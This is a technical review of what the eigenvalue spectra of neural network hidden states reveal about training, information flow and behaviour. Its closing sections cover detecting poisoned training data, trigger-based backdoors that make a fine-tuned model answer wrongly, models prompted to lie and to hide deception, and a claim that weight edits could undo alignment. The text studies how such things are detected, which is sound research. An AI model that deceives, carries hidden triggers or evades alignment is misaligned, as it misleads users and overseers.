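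The two papers by Liu, Paquette and Sous look the most contradictory, but the stage of training may explain the difference. In the clock model, a steep tail early in training means that many modes are still far from converged. The 2025 paper links larger exponents to better generalisation and finds that they rise during fine-tuning, when most of the learning is already done. A steep spectrum at that stage could have a different cause. This explanation is tentative, because neither paper compares early and late exponents with both outcomes in the same runs.

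Neither a steep nor a flat spectrum is a reliable sign of good training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that the largest exponents, particularly those above 1, occurred in the deep layers of models that hadn't trained at all. The flattest of Wang's fine-tuned Qwen models had overfitted to eight repeated examples. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* found that spectra flattened in most layers of an image transformer during training, but the flattening may not itself be useful.

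The best-supported rule for choosing between training runs is that those with a flatter spectral tail early in training tend to need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The rule is limited to runs that share an architecture and for which the researcher fixed the layer, ranks and time of measurement beforehand. To test it convincingly, researchers would fix these three choices on small models, predict the best batch size for a new architecture, and compare that prediction with one based on early loss.

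## Whether the eigenvalues show how information moves between layers

The eigenvalues of a layer's hidden states describe how widely those states spread, and that spread can change while the information stays the same. The eigenvalues alone therefore don't show how information moves through a network. Tracing that movement also requires a measurement that involves two layers at once.

Shenk and colleagues, and later Jha and Reagen, nevertheless present spectra as a way to study information flow. To get from an eigenvalue to a route, we would have to reason like this:

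1. A leading eigenvalue changes during training.
2. So variance has moved into or out of the leading direction.
3. So the layer carries a different amount of information.
4. So we know which way information travels through the network.

The second statement mostly follows from the first, although total variance isn't fixed, so $\lambda_1$ can grow without any other direction losing variance. The third and fourth statements don't follow.

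### What information means here

The mutual information between an input $X$ and a hidden state $T$ is the average amount by which knowing $T$ reduces uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t}p(x,t)\log_2\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}=H(X)-H(X\mid T).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the input. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits. If a layer gives each of them a different hidden state, it carries both bits. If it gives inputs 1 and 2 the same hidden state, and likewise inputs 3 and 4, identifying the input takes one more question, so the layer carries only 1 bit.

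Processing can't add information about the input. If a network computes $T_2$ from $T_1$ alone, then

$$I(X;T_1)\ge I(X;T_2),$$

because anyone who has $T_1$ can run the next layer and obtain $T_2$. This rule is the data processing inequality. In a transformer, it applies to the hidden states of all the tokens together. A single token's hidden state can gain information about earlier tokens, because attention brings it in. A covariance matrix pooled over tokens doesn't record which positions that information came from.

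An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same hidden state. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why this makes the exact mutual information between input and hidden state useless for following training. If the inputs are continuous and the activation function is smooth and always increasing, such as tanh, the mutual information is infinite, because the hidden state can encode the input with unlimited precision. If there are instead 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training, because almost any choice of weights gives each input a different hidden state.

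The usual remedy is to assume noise. We replace the hidden state $h$ with $T=h+Z$, where $Z$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Hidden states much closer together than $\sigma$ become hard to tell apart, so the information is finite and depends on how far apart the states are. But the network contains no such noise, so the researcher has to choose $\sigma$.

### From eigenvalues to bits

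If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, their eigenvalues and the noise level determine the information exactly:

$$I(X;T)=\frac12\sum_i\log_2\left(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, the eigenvalues 9 and 1 carry 2.16 bits, while 5 and 5 carry 2.58 bits, although the total variance is 10 in both cases. So $\lambda_1$ can fall from 9 to 5 while the information rises, because the logarithm makes each extra unit of variance add less information than the one before.

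The choice of noise can even decide which of two layers carries more:

| Noise variance | Bits with eigenvalues 20 and 0 | Bits with eigenvalues 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 5.36 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, so the formula gives only an upper limit, because a Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. The limit can be far too high. Suppose the hidden states lie at two points on a line, −3 and 3, equally often. The variance is 9 and the formula gives 1.66 bits, but two points can't carry more than 1 bit. If the points move apart to −30 and 30, the formula gives 4.91 bits, but the true value is still at most 1 bit. A classifier that pushes two classes further apart late in training would produce this kind of growth in $\lambda_1$.

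### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers have already argued at length about a measurement with the same weakness. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small tanh networks on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs. To get useful estimates of information, they sorted each unit's activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Information about the label rose quickly, and then information about the input fell slowly for most of the training run. They called this fall compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. The idea came from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest of the input.

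Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh, and the compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explained the difference with a single unit that computes $\tanh(wX)$ from a standard normal input. With a weight of $w=1$, its outputs spread over all the bins. With a large weight, nearly all of them pile up in the two outermost bins, so the binned information approaches 1 bit. Working this through for 30 bins gives:

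| Weight | Variance of the output | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | About 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 0.92 | About 2.0 bits |

In this one-unit layer, $\lambda_1$ more than doubles while the measured information falls by more than half.

Saxe and colleagues also found networks that generalised without compressing. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the network's information about that part fell, even though its information about the whole input could rise. Measuring only the total can therefore miss which information the network is discarding.

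Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true information in the original tanh networks had to be constant, so the falling curves must have come from the bins. The bins had actually measured clustering, or how closely the hidden states of one class bunch together. To get a meaningful quantity, Goldfeld and colleagues built the noise into the network and trained with it. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the number of validation errors stayed at about 50 when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. Information fell in some of their noisy networks, and its changes always followed the degree of clustering.

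This makes the noise level less arbitrary, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For one small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, but the researchers used only 4 million after checking that the estimate was stable. The method can't handle a language model's layer with 4,096 activations.

Later studies found that compression occurs in some networks but not all. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) scaled the assumed noise to each layer's activity and found compression in some ReLU runs but not in others. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by using networks whose activations take only a limited set of values, and still found that compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function.

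### The same function with different eigenvalues

Recall that we can scale up the weights and offset leading into a ReLU unit, and scale down the weights leading out of it, without changing the network's function. If we rescale every unit in a layer equally, the eigenvalue shares stay the same, but rescaling a single unit changes them. Suppose three uncorrelated units have variances 6, 3 and 1, and we multiply the third unit's output by ten:

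| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 6, 3, 1 | 100, 6, 3 |
| Share of $\lambda_1$ | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian formula with unit noise | 2.90 bits | 5.73 bits |

The least variable unit now provides the leading direction, even though the network's output is still the same for every input. Assuming a noise level doesn't fix this, because the noise stays the same size while the hidden states grow. Saxe and colleagues describe the same problem in a family of linear networks that compute identical functions but have different amounts of information once we assume noise.

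Weight decay keeps a ReLU unit's scale from drifting freely during training, according to a derivation by Lee (2026) in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*. The derivation uses the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights, counting the offset as an incoming weight. Small gradient steps leave this difference almost unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it at every step. With Lee's settings, the initial difference falls to about a third of its size every 5,000 steps.

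This makes rescaling less of a concern when we compare late checkpoints from one run with weight decay. It is still a concern when we compare networks trained in different ways, and the derivation holds only approximately for AdamW.

Networks can be equally accurate and still have very different hidden states. Gu (2026) trained two models to imitate a known system, one from its final answers alone and the other from its intermediate states as well. Both reached an accuracy of 99.75%, but the first model's intermediate states were 59 times further from the correct ones than the second's. Gu didn't compare the models' spectra, so this result doesn't show that spectra are misleading.

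### The same eigenvalues with a different route

Now suppose that two successive layers both have eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1. It looks as if the dominant signal passed straight through. But the second layer may have computed its hidden state $g$ from the first layer's $h$ like this:

$$g_1=\frac{h_1}{\sqrt6},\qquad g_2=h_2,\qquad g_3=\sqrt6\,h_3.$$

If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are uncorrelated with variances 6, 3 and 1, then $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ have variances 1, 3 and 6. The layer has shrunk the strongest signal until it is the weakest and amplified the weakest until it is the strongest, but the spectrum is unchanged.

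To see how information moves between two layers, we have to know how their hidden states vary together, or what the second layer does to the output of the first. Saving each layer's eigenvectors wouldn't be enough. In a plain network, the activations of two layers are different quantities, so the angle between an eigenvector of one layer and an eigenvector of the next has no meaning. Transformer blocks share the coordinates of the residual stream, so their eigenvectors can be compared, but two blocks can have similar leading eigenvectors for unrelated reasons.

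### Statistical dependence between neighbouring layers

Hu, Bu and Príncipe (2023), in *Feature Learning in Image Hierarchies using Functional Maximal Correlation*, track eigenvalues that do belong to a pair of layers. They look for a function of the lower layer's features and a function of the upper layer's features that are as strongly correlated as possible, then for a second pair of functions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each eigenvalue $\sigma_k$ is a squared correlation, so it lies between 0 and 1. They summarise the total dependence by

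$$\sum_k\log(1-\sigma_k),$$

which becomes more negative as the dependence grows. For Gaussian variables and linear functions, this sum is exactly minus twice the mutual information in natural units.

The quantity is finite, even though the network is deterministic, because the lower layer's features describe one small patch of the image and the upper layer's describe a larger patch that contains it. The small patch doesn't determine the rest of the larger one.

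This method avoids both problems above. It divides out each layer's covariance, so rescaling a unit has no effect, and it matches directions in one layer with directions in the next.

Hu and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recorded the 20 largest eigenvalues between each pair of neighbouring layers over 50,000 training steps. They compared three kinds of training:

| What the network learned from | Leading eigenvalues in the middle layers |
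|---|---|
| Relationships between patches within an image | No rise followed by a fall |
| Distorted versions of the same image | Rose, then fell slightly |
| Different images of the same class | Rose, then fell further and stayed lower |

The results suggest that the network first captures the main ways in which images vary, then discards those it doesn't need to tell classes apart. Their order supports this, since class labels require the least detail and produced the largest fall. However, the evidence consists of heat maps without error bars. The networks also trained on an objective built from the same kind of dependence, so an ordinary classifier might behave differently.

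### Weights that line up

Lee compares neighbouring layers through their weights. A singular value decomposition gives each weight matrix's input and output directions in order of strength. The line-up of two layers is

$$\left|u_1(W_i)\cdot v_1(W_{i+1})\right|,$$

where $u_1(W_i)$ is the strongest output direction of one layer and $v_1(W_{i+1})$ is the strongest input direction of the next. A value of 1 means that the second layer responds most to exactly what the first produces most strongly. Two unrelated directions in Lee's networks would give about 0.05.

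Lee trained 512 five-layer ReLU networks with AdamW to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions. The average line-up rose steeply until step 30,000 and stayed close to 1 from step 50,000. Another 512 networks trained with random noise in every weight update had a weaker line-up late in training:

| Layers | Line-up in the noisy networks |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.28 |

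Layers 2 and 3 aren't aligned because the strongest output direction of layer 2 includes many units that ReLU often switches off. When those units are off, layer 3 doesn't receive their part of the signal. So in a nonlinear network, a layer's strongest weights don't necessarily show what it passes on.

To measure influence directly, Lee copied each network during training, changed one layer of the copy slightly, and trained the copy alongside the original. Late in training, the change affected neighbouring layers most, those two layers away less, and those three layers away least. This order held in 99.6% of the AdamW networks, compared with 30.3% early in training.

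That is strong evidence about how layers affect one another's learning, which Lee distinguishes from how a signal passes through the network when it computes an answer. The same order appeared in all 14 AdamW networks that had memorised their training examples without learning anything that worked on new ones. Organised interaction between layers therefore doesn't mean that the network has learned a general rule.

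Rescaling a single ReLU unit can also change the alignment between adjacent layers, because it tilts one layer's strongest output direction towards that unit and the next layer's strongest input direction away from it.

### Coupling between transformer blocks

A transformer block isn't a single weight matrix, so Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, use its Jacobian, which here covers only what the block adds to a token's vector. They decompose the Jacobians of two blocks,

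$$J_a=U_aS_aV_a^{\top},\qquad J_b=U_bS_bV_b^{\top},$$

and compute $A=U_b^{\top}J_aV_b$. If the blocks act along the same directions, $A$ is diagonal. The measure of mismatch is the size of the off-diagonal part of $A$ divided by the size of $A$, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries.

For example, suppose $J_a$ stretches the horizontal direction by 3 and leaves the vertical one alone. If $J_b$ also acts along the horizontal and vertical directions, the mismatch is 0, whatever its strengths. If $J_b$ acts along the two diagonals instead, then

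$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the mismatch is $\sqrt2/\sqrt{10}\approx0.45$.

In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling started low and grew throughout training. By the end, it was strongest between adjacent blocks. Across independently trained base models, average coupling accounted for 75% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than model size or depth did. This correlation doesn't establish that coupling improves scores, because better models also differ in data and training methods, and nobody changed a language model's coupling to test whether its scores would change.

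Coupling shows that two blocks would amplify the same small changes, but not whether real text produces changes in those directions. Two blocks could be perfectly coupled along a direction in which the hidden states barely vary.

### Effective rank from layer to layer

Some researchers track one summary of the spectrum across layers and interpret a fall as the network discarding information. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, do this with artificial data whose structure they know exactly. Their sequences use 16 tokens, and a fixed table gives the probability of each token following another. A token's influence on later tokens nearly vanishes after about five steps in one dataset and lasts for about 31 steps in the other.

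They trained a network with six residual blocks and no attention to fill in missing tokens, then measured the effective rank at every layer, using shares of the singular values:

| Data | Input to the first block | After the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Short memory, untrained network | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Short memory, trained network | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Long memory, trained network | About 11 | No collapse, 8 to 11 throughout |

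Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network compresses what is irrelevant to its task and preserves what is relevant. The design of the experiment doesn't support this. Without attention, the network processes every position separately, and it receives a vector of zeros in place of a missing token. It therefore can't use the surrounding tokens, as they acknowledge, and its best guess is always the overall frequency of each token.

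Another problem is that the loss covers only the missing positions, while the effective ranks come from complete sequences. The loss therefore never depended on the hidden states in the table, so their collapse must be a side effect of learning what to output for a vector of zeros.

The fall in effective rank from 14.4 to 1.7 also doesn't show that information was lost. With 16 tokens and no attention, each layer has at most 16 different hidden states. These could all lie along a single line, and a later layer could in principle still identify the token as long as no two coincide. Based on the token frequencies, a token carries about 3.9 bits in the short-memory data and 3.2 bits in the long-memory data, yet the effective rank ended much lower for the short-memory data.

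The way the rank is measured can make a network seem to collapse when it hasn't. When Haggi-Mani and Rish averaged the hidden states over each sequence before computing the rank, the long-memory network also seemed to collapse. The averages formed clusters because each sequence had lingered on a few tokens, not because of anything the network did.

### What a spectrum adds

Weights and Jacobians describe how strongly a layer would pass on a signal, while the spectrum describes how much signal there is. Together they can show where a leading eigenvalue comes from. If a linear layer computes $g=Wh$, and $v_i$ and $u_k$ are the principal directions of $h$ and $g$, then

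$$\lambda_k(g)=\sum_i\lambda_i(h)\,\big(u_k^{\top}Wv_i\big)^2.$$

Each term is the variance that direction $i$ of the first layer contributes to direction $k$ of the second. In the example where both layers have eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, the second layer's leading eigenvalue, $1\times6=6$, comes entirely from the first layer's weakest direction. The first layer's strongest direction produces the second layer's smallest eigenvalue, $6\times\frac16=1$.

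For a transformer block, we could replace $W$ with the block's Jacobian, including the residual connection. The result would be approximate, because the Jacobian varies between inputs and attention also brings in variance from other tokens. Computing Jacobians at every layer and checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so it would be more practical to track the eigenvalues throughout training and compute Jacobians only around the layers and steps where $\lambda_1$ changes sharply.

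This traces variance, and converting variance to information still requires an assumed noise level. Once a researcher has justified one, for instance by showing that the network works equally well with that much noise, the Gaussian formula gives an upper limit on how much information the layer can carry. A low limit would rule out a large flow of information through that layer, but a high limit, or a rise in $\lambda_1$, would not show how much information the layer carries.

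## Whether the leading directions drive behaviour

A direction drives behaviour if changing the hidden states along it changes what the network does. One way to test this is to delete the leading directions from a trained model and check whether it still answers questions correctly. In the most direct test of this kind, six language models still answered correctly. The best evidence that the leading directions do drive behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, where networks that lose almost all the variance in their last hidden layer stop working.

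### Deleting the leading directions

Li and colleagues tested six finished language models. They either removed the top 10 or 50 principal directions from the hidden states or kept only those directions, then measured accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science test:

| Model | Intact | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
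| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the leading directions never lowered accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. When only the top 10 directions were kept, every model scored below the 0.25 expected from guessing. A damaged model can score below chance if it consistently picks the wrong kind of answer, such as a short one.

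The poor results with 10 directions are weak evidence about the leading directions in particular, because almost any choice of 10 would probably have failed. Pythia-1B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so keeping 10 discards more than 99% of them. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that six other language models needed 70% to 90% of their final-layer dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity.

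The removal results are more informative. They show that these models don't need the variation along their top 50 directions to answer SciQ questions, at least at the point where Li and colleagues removed it. But Li and colleagues didn't compare this with removing 50 random directions, which might have been just as harmless, so the test doesn't show that leading directions matter less than others. SciQ is also a single task, and choosing among four answers may require less of a model than writing one.

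Li and colleagues don't report which layer or tokens they applied the projection to. Delisle and Tan found in Pythia-160M that massive activations can dominate $\lambda_1$ in the middle layers but not after the final normalisation. Deleting the top directions in a middle layer might therefore mostly remove one token's massive activation, while deleting them after the final normalisation would remove ordinary variation.

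The effect of a deletion also depends on whether it preserves the mean, since a model's output can depend on a large constant without depending on the variation around it. Quemy's deletions keep the mean and remove only the variation.

### Comparisons with random directions

In Quemy's experiments on GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer, and the top 32 account for 99%. Keeping only those 32 raised perplexity from 29 to 269, while keeping only 32 random directions raised it to about 29,000. So the high-variance directions aren't enough for the model to work well, but they are far more useful than random ones.

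In a second experiment, Quemy added small vectors to the final hidden state and measured how much each one changed the predicted probabilities. Each vector was 5% as long as a typical hidden state.

| Direction of the added vector | Average change in predictions (KL divergence, in nats) |
|---|---|
| The eight directions to which the output is most sensitive | 6.0 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
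| The eight directions with the most variance | 0.12 |

The output is about five times less sensitive to the leading directions than to random ones, when the hidden states are disturbed by vectors of equal length. But hidden states naturally vary more along the leading directions, so the same disturbance is smaller relative to that variation. If the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a vector of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first and a full standard deviation along the second. A direction's effect on real text depends on how far the hidden states move along it as well as on the output's sensitivity, and the experiment measures only the sensitivity.

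GPT-2 may also be an extreme case. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, variance is spread over many more directions, and ranking directions by variance works about as well as ranking them by their effect on the output scores. Keeping 32 directions gave Pythia-70M a perplexity of 276 when they were ranked by variance and 285 when they were ranked by effect. The mismatch between a direction's variance and its effect on the output was clearest where one or two directions dominated the spectrum.

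*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-2's residual stream and proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. The formula is reasonable, but the paper's conclusion that importance must be spread broadly doesn't follow from its premises that sensitivity is roughly uniform and variance is concentrated, because multiplying a concentrated quantity by a uniform one leaves it concentrated. Importance can be spread out only if sensitivity is low where variance is high, as Quemy found in GPT-2's final layer.

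*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares the main axes of variance with the direction that corresponds to the model's chosen token. In the final layer of several instruction-tuned models, the angle between them averaged 73° to 82°, depending on the prompts. These angles are only weak evidence that models separate the two, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

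### How a small variance can decide the output

Suppose that a hidden state has two independent coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the network computes

$$y = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2,$$

answering "yes" if $y$ is positive and "no" if it is negative. The variance of $y$ is $w_1^2\lambda_1 + w_2^2\lambda_2$, so each direction contributes its eigenvalue times its squared weight, as in Levin and colleagues' pruning score. Take these values:

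| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the coordinate | +10 or −10 | +1 or −1 |
| Share of the hidden-state variance | 99% | 1% |
| Weight | 0.01 | 3 |
| Contribution to $y$ | +0.1 or −0.1 | +3 or −3 |

The answer always depends on direction 2. Deleting direction 1 never changes an answer. If we delete direction 2 instead, the network answers according to $z_1$, which matches its original answer only half the time.

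### Why equally useful features differ in variance

Ordinary training can produce this kind of imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on new examples.

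In a later discussion, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025, *Representation biases*) reported that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. Because a tenfold difference in variance is only about a 3.2-fold difference in distance, the network can give both features an equal effect on its output by making the hard feature's weights about 3.2 times as large.

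Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features. They computed the average difference between hidden states with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This changed the network's answer about that feature but didn't affect its answer about the other one unless the intervention was extremely large. Changing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller intervention.

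They also varied the training to find out where the imbalance comes from.

**Learning order.** The network normally learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

**Complexity.** A network has only one natural way to represent the value of a single input, but several ways to work out whether a sum is odd. It can mix these methods, which spreads the relevant variance over more directions. The gap in variance between the easy and hard features disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance related to the hard feature's four inputs and also trained that feature first.

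**Prevalence.** Features present in 10% of the examples had less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because it gets more updates for them. But part of this difference would arise even if both features moved the hidden state the same distance $D$, because the earlier formula for the gap between two groups, $f(1-f)D^2$, gives a variance of $0.25D^2$ for the common feature and $0.09D^2$ for the rare one.

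The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing, particularly while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. $\lambda_1$ could therefore rise while the network is learning something that mostly affects a different direction.

The same bias makes it risky to summarise a network by its leading directions. With only its top two directions, one of these networks still output the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which required at least four. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy on the easy feature more than on the hard one.

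Simple features don't always dominate. In one experiment, residual image networks learned colour first but represented shape more strongly. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

A high-variance feature can still shape later learning and behaviour, even if it has no special role in the original network. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, which had the higher variance.

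### Rank collapse in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) followed policies throughout training on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They recorded how many directions were needed to account for 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer. Dividing this count by the layer's width gives layer saturation.

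This rank eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot experiments, which covered each task with two activation functions. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. In the collapsed policies that Moalla and colleagues examined, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input. The output then depended only on a constant offset, so the policy chose among its actions with the same probabilities in every situation.

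If the last hidden state is the same for every input, the output must be too, so variance and behaviour are necessarily linked at this extreme. It is harder to establish whether a falling rank causes problems before that point.

Moalla and colleagues propose a way it could. They used PPO, a popular training method that collects a batch of experience and updates the policy on it several times. PPO stops increasing an action's probability in a given situation once it exceeds the old probability by a set proportion, such as 10%. But updates for one situation can still affect another.

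Suppose the last hidden layer has collapsed to a single number, which is 1 in situation A and 2 in situation B. The policy chooses between two actions, and the probability of the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta h}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\delta$ is a weight that starts at zero. Both probabilities therefore start at 50%. Updates for situation A can increase $\delta$ until that situation reaches its limit of 55%, when $\delta$ is about 0.2. By then, the probability in situation B is already about 60%, an increase of 20%. With more directions available, the policy could adjust the two situations more independently.

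The recordings fit this account near the collapse. Probabilities moved far outside PPO's limits when the rank was in single digits, but at higher ranks the size of these violations was not significantly related to the rank.

Interventions strengthen the causal case. Moalla and colleagues penalised large changes to the inputs of the last hidden layer's activation function during each round of updates. The penalty raised the rank, kept more units active and reduced violations of PPO's limits. In two games, none of the runs with the penalty collapsed. But the penalty changed all these things together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

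Another intervention shows that a higher rank isn't always better. Moalla and colleagues made the policy share its hidden layers with the network that predicts future rewards. In two games with frequent rewards, this removed the highest ranks as well as the lowest, and it helped prevent collapse. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the rank collapsed completely and performance collapsed with it. Phoenix was one of the games where sharing had helped, but sharing became harmful there when the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards.

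Researchers using different rank measures could also disagree about when a collapse began. Moalla and colleagues compared five measures, whose average correlations over training ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Effective rank agreed closely with the number of directions needed for 99% of the variance, because both depend on each direction's share of a total. Two measures that count every singular value above a small cut-off formed a separate group. A direction with 0.01% of the variance barely affects effective rank, but it can add as much to such a count as the leading direction does.

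None of these measures is $\lambda_1$ itself, so although the study supports monitoring for an extreme loss of dimensions, it does not justify treating every change in a leading eigenvalue as a change in behaviour. The policies were also small networks without normalisation layers, unlike language models.

### Detecting hallucinations and poisoned data

Spectra can also help classify what a trained model is doing, whether or not the leading directions cause it. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, in models with 1 to 7 billion weights. As a model generates an answer, the program combines the hidden states of several layers over a sliding window of recent tokens and extracts 22 numbers from their spectrum, including the leading eigenvalues and the ratio of $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$. A small recurrent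 network trained on labelled examples classifies the answer from the sequence of these numbers.

The detector's best version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen factual one, so random guessing would get 0.5. On LLaMa-7B it scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the best competing method. The best set of three spectral features reached only 0.79, so no single eigenvalue accounted for most of the detector's performance.

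The main weakness is that, for each passage of text, the factual answers were replies to a question about that passage, while the hallucinated ones were replies to an unrelated question. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise a mismatch between passage and question, which doesn't always accompany a false statement. Accuracy rose sharply within the first few tokens of the answer, as we would expect if the detector relied on this mismatch. A stricter test would compare true and false answers to the same question.

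Leading directions can also reveal poisoned training examples, which an attacker has altered so that the network learns a hidden response to a trigger. Suppose 5% of the images labelled "dog" are poisoned, and their hidden states lie 10 units from those of the real dogs. The gap adds a variance of $0.05\times0.95\times10^2=4.75$ along the line between the two groups. If no other direction within the class has a variance above 3, this line becomes roughly the leading direction.

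We can then rank the images by their squared distance from the class mean along the leading direction. The centre of the poisoned group scores about 90 and that of the real dogs 0.25, so removing the highest-scoring images removes most of the poisoned ones. If the groups were only 5 units apart, the gap would add just 1.19 to the variance, and the leading direction might reflect something harmless, such as the background of the photographs. This defence, usually called spectral signatures, uses an already trained network to find unusual images in the training data, but it doesn't show how the network will respond to the trigger.

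### Tests on deception

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested a spectral statistic on lies told by finished language models with up to 7 billion weights. It is called residual rank, and it measures how much of the hidden states of a single text lies outside the top eight directions:

$$1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i\sigma_i},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are singular values. A higher value means that the leading directions have a smaller share.

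Nyoma fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 small to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger and correctly otherwise. A second copy was trained to give only wrong answers. Average residual rank was 0.165 for the first model's triggered answers, 0.076 for its untriggered answers and 0.077 for the second model's answers. Nyoma concludes that residual rank detects a conflict with what the model has learned, not just a wrong answer.

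Nyoma then tested larger models without fine-tuning. When Nyoma told Qwen2.5-7B to lie as part of a story, residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on all 40 facts. In another test, two models had to invent their own falsehoods to win a bluffing game. Residual rank was again higher for the lie in every pair, even when Nyoma told the models to hide the deception.

The prompts are a serious confounder because the lying model received a different one in every comparison, with a trigger, a story or other instructions. More tokens alone can raise residual rank. A text with eight tokens has at most eight nonzero singular values, so its residual rank is zero, while sixteen perpendicular hidden states of equal length have a residual rank of 0.5.

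Nyoma tried to control for this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by lengthening the honest prompts with repetitions of the word "Note:". Residual rank was then 0.179 for the honest answers and 0.238 for the lies. But residual rank measures variety, and repeating one word adds less variety than a set of instructions does. A better control would pad the honest prompts with equally varied text, or give an honest and a deceptive model exactly the same prompt.

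Nyoma also tested whether a direction could cause lying, using the average difference between the hidden states for lies and for honest answers rather than a leading eigenvector. This difference was easy to detect, but adding it to the hidden states never produced a specific, plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth.

*Rift* examines finished models that Nyoma trained or prompted to lie. It doesn't follow the leading eigenvalues while a model acquires a hidden goal or learns to deceive without instructions. *Small Singular Values Matter* gives one reason to look beyond the leading directions, though its finding concerns weights rather than hidden states. It reports that removing the smallest singular values from the weights did much more damage after fine-tuning for a task than before, and suggests that removing them could also undo a model's alignment.

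A sound test would start with several pairs of training runs that differ only in whether the data teach the deceptive behaviour. At every checkpoint, researchers would measure both models on the same prompts and separately record whether each one deceives. They would choose the layer and the statistic using some of the pairs, then make predictions for the others.

To test whether the leading directions cause the deception, researchers would remove the variation along those directions while preserving the mean. They would compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions, and with that of removing other directions that hold the same amount of variance. If the leading directions drive the deception, removing them should reduce it more than the other removals do, without causing a similar loss of general ability.

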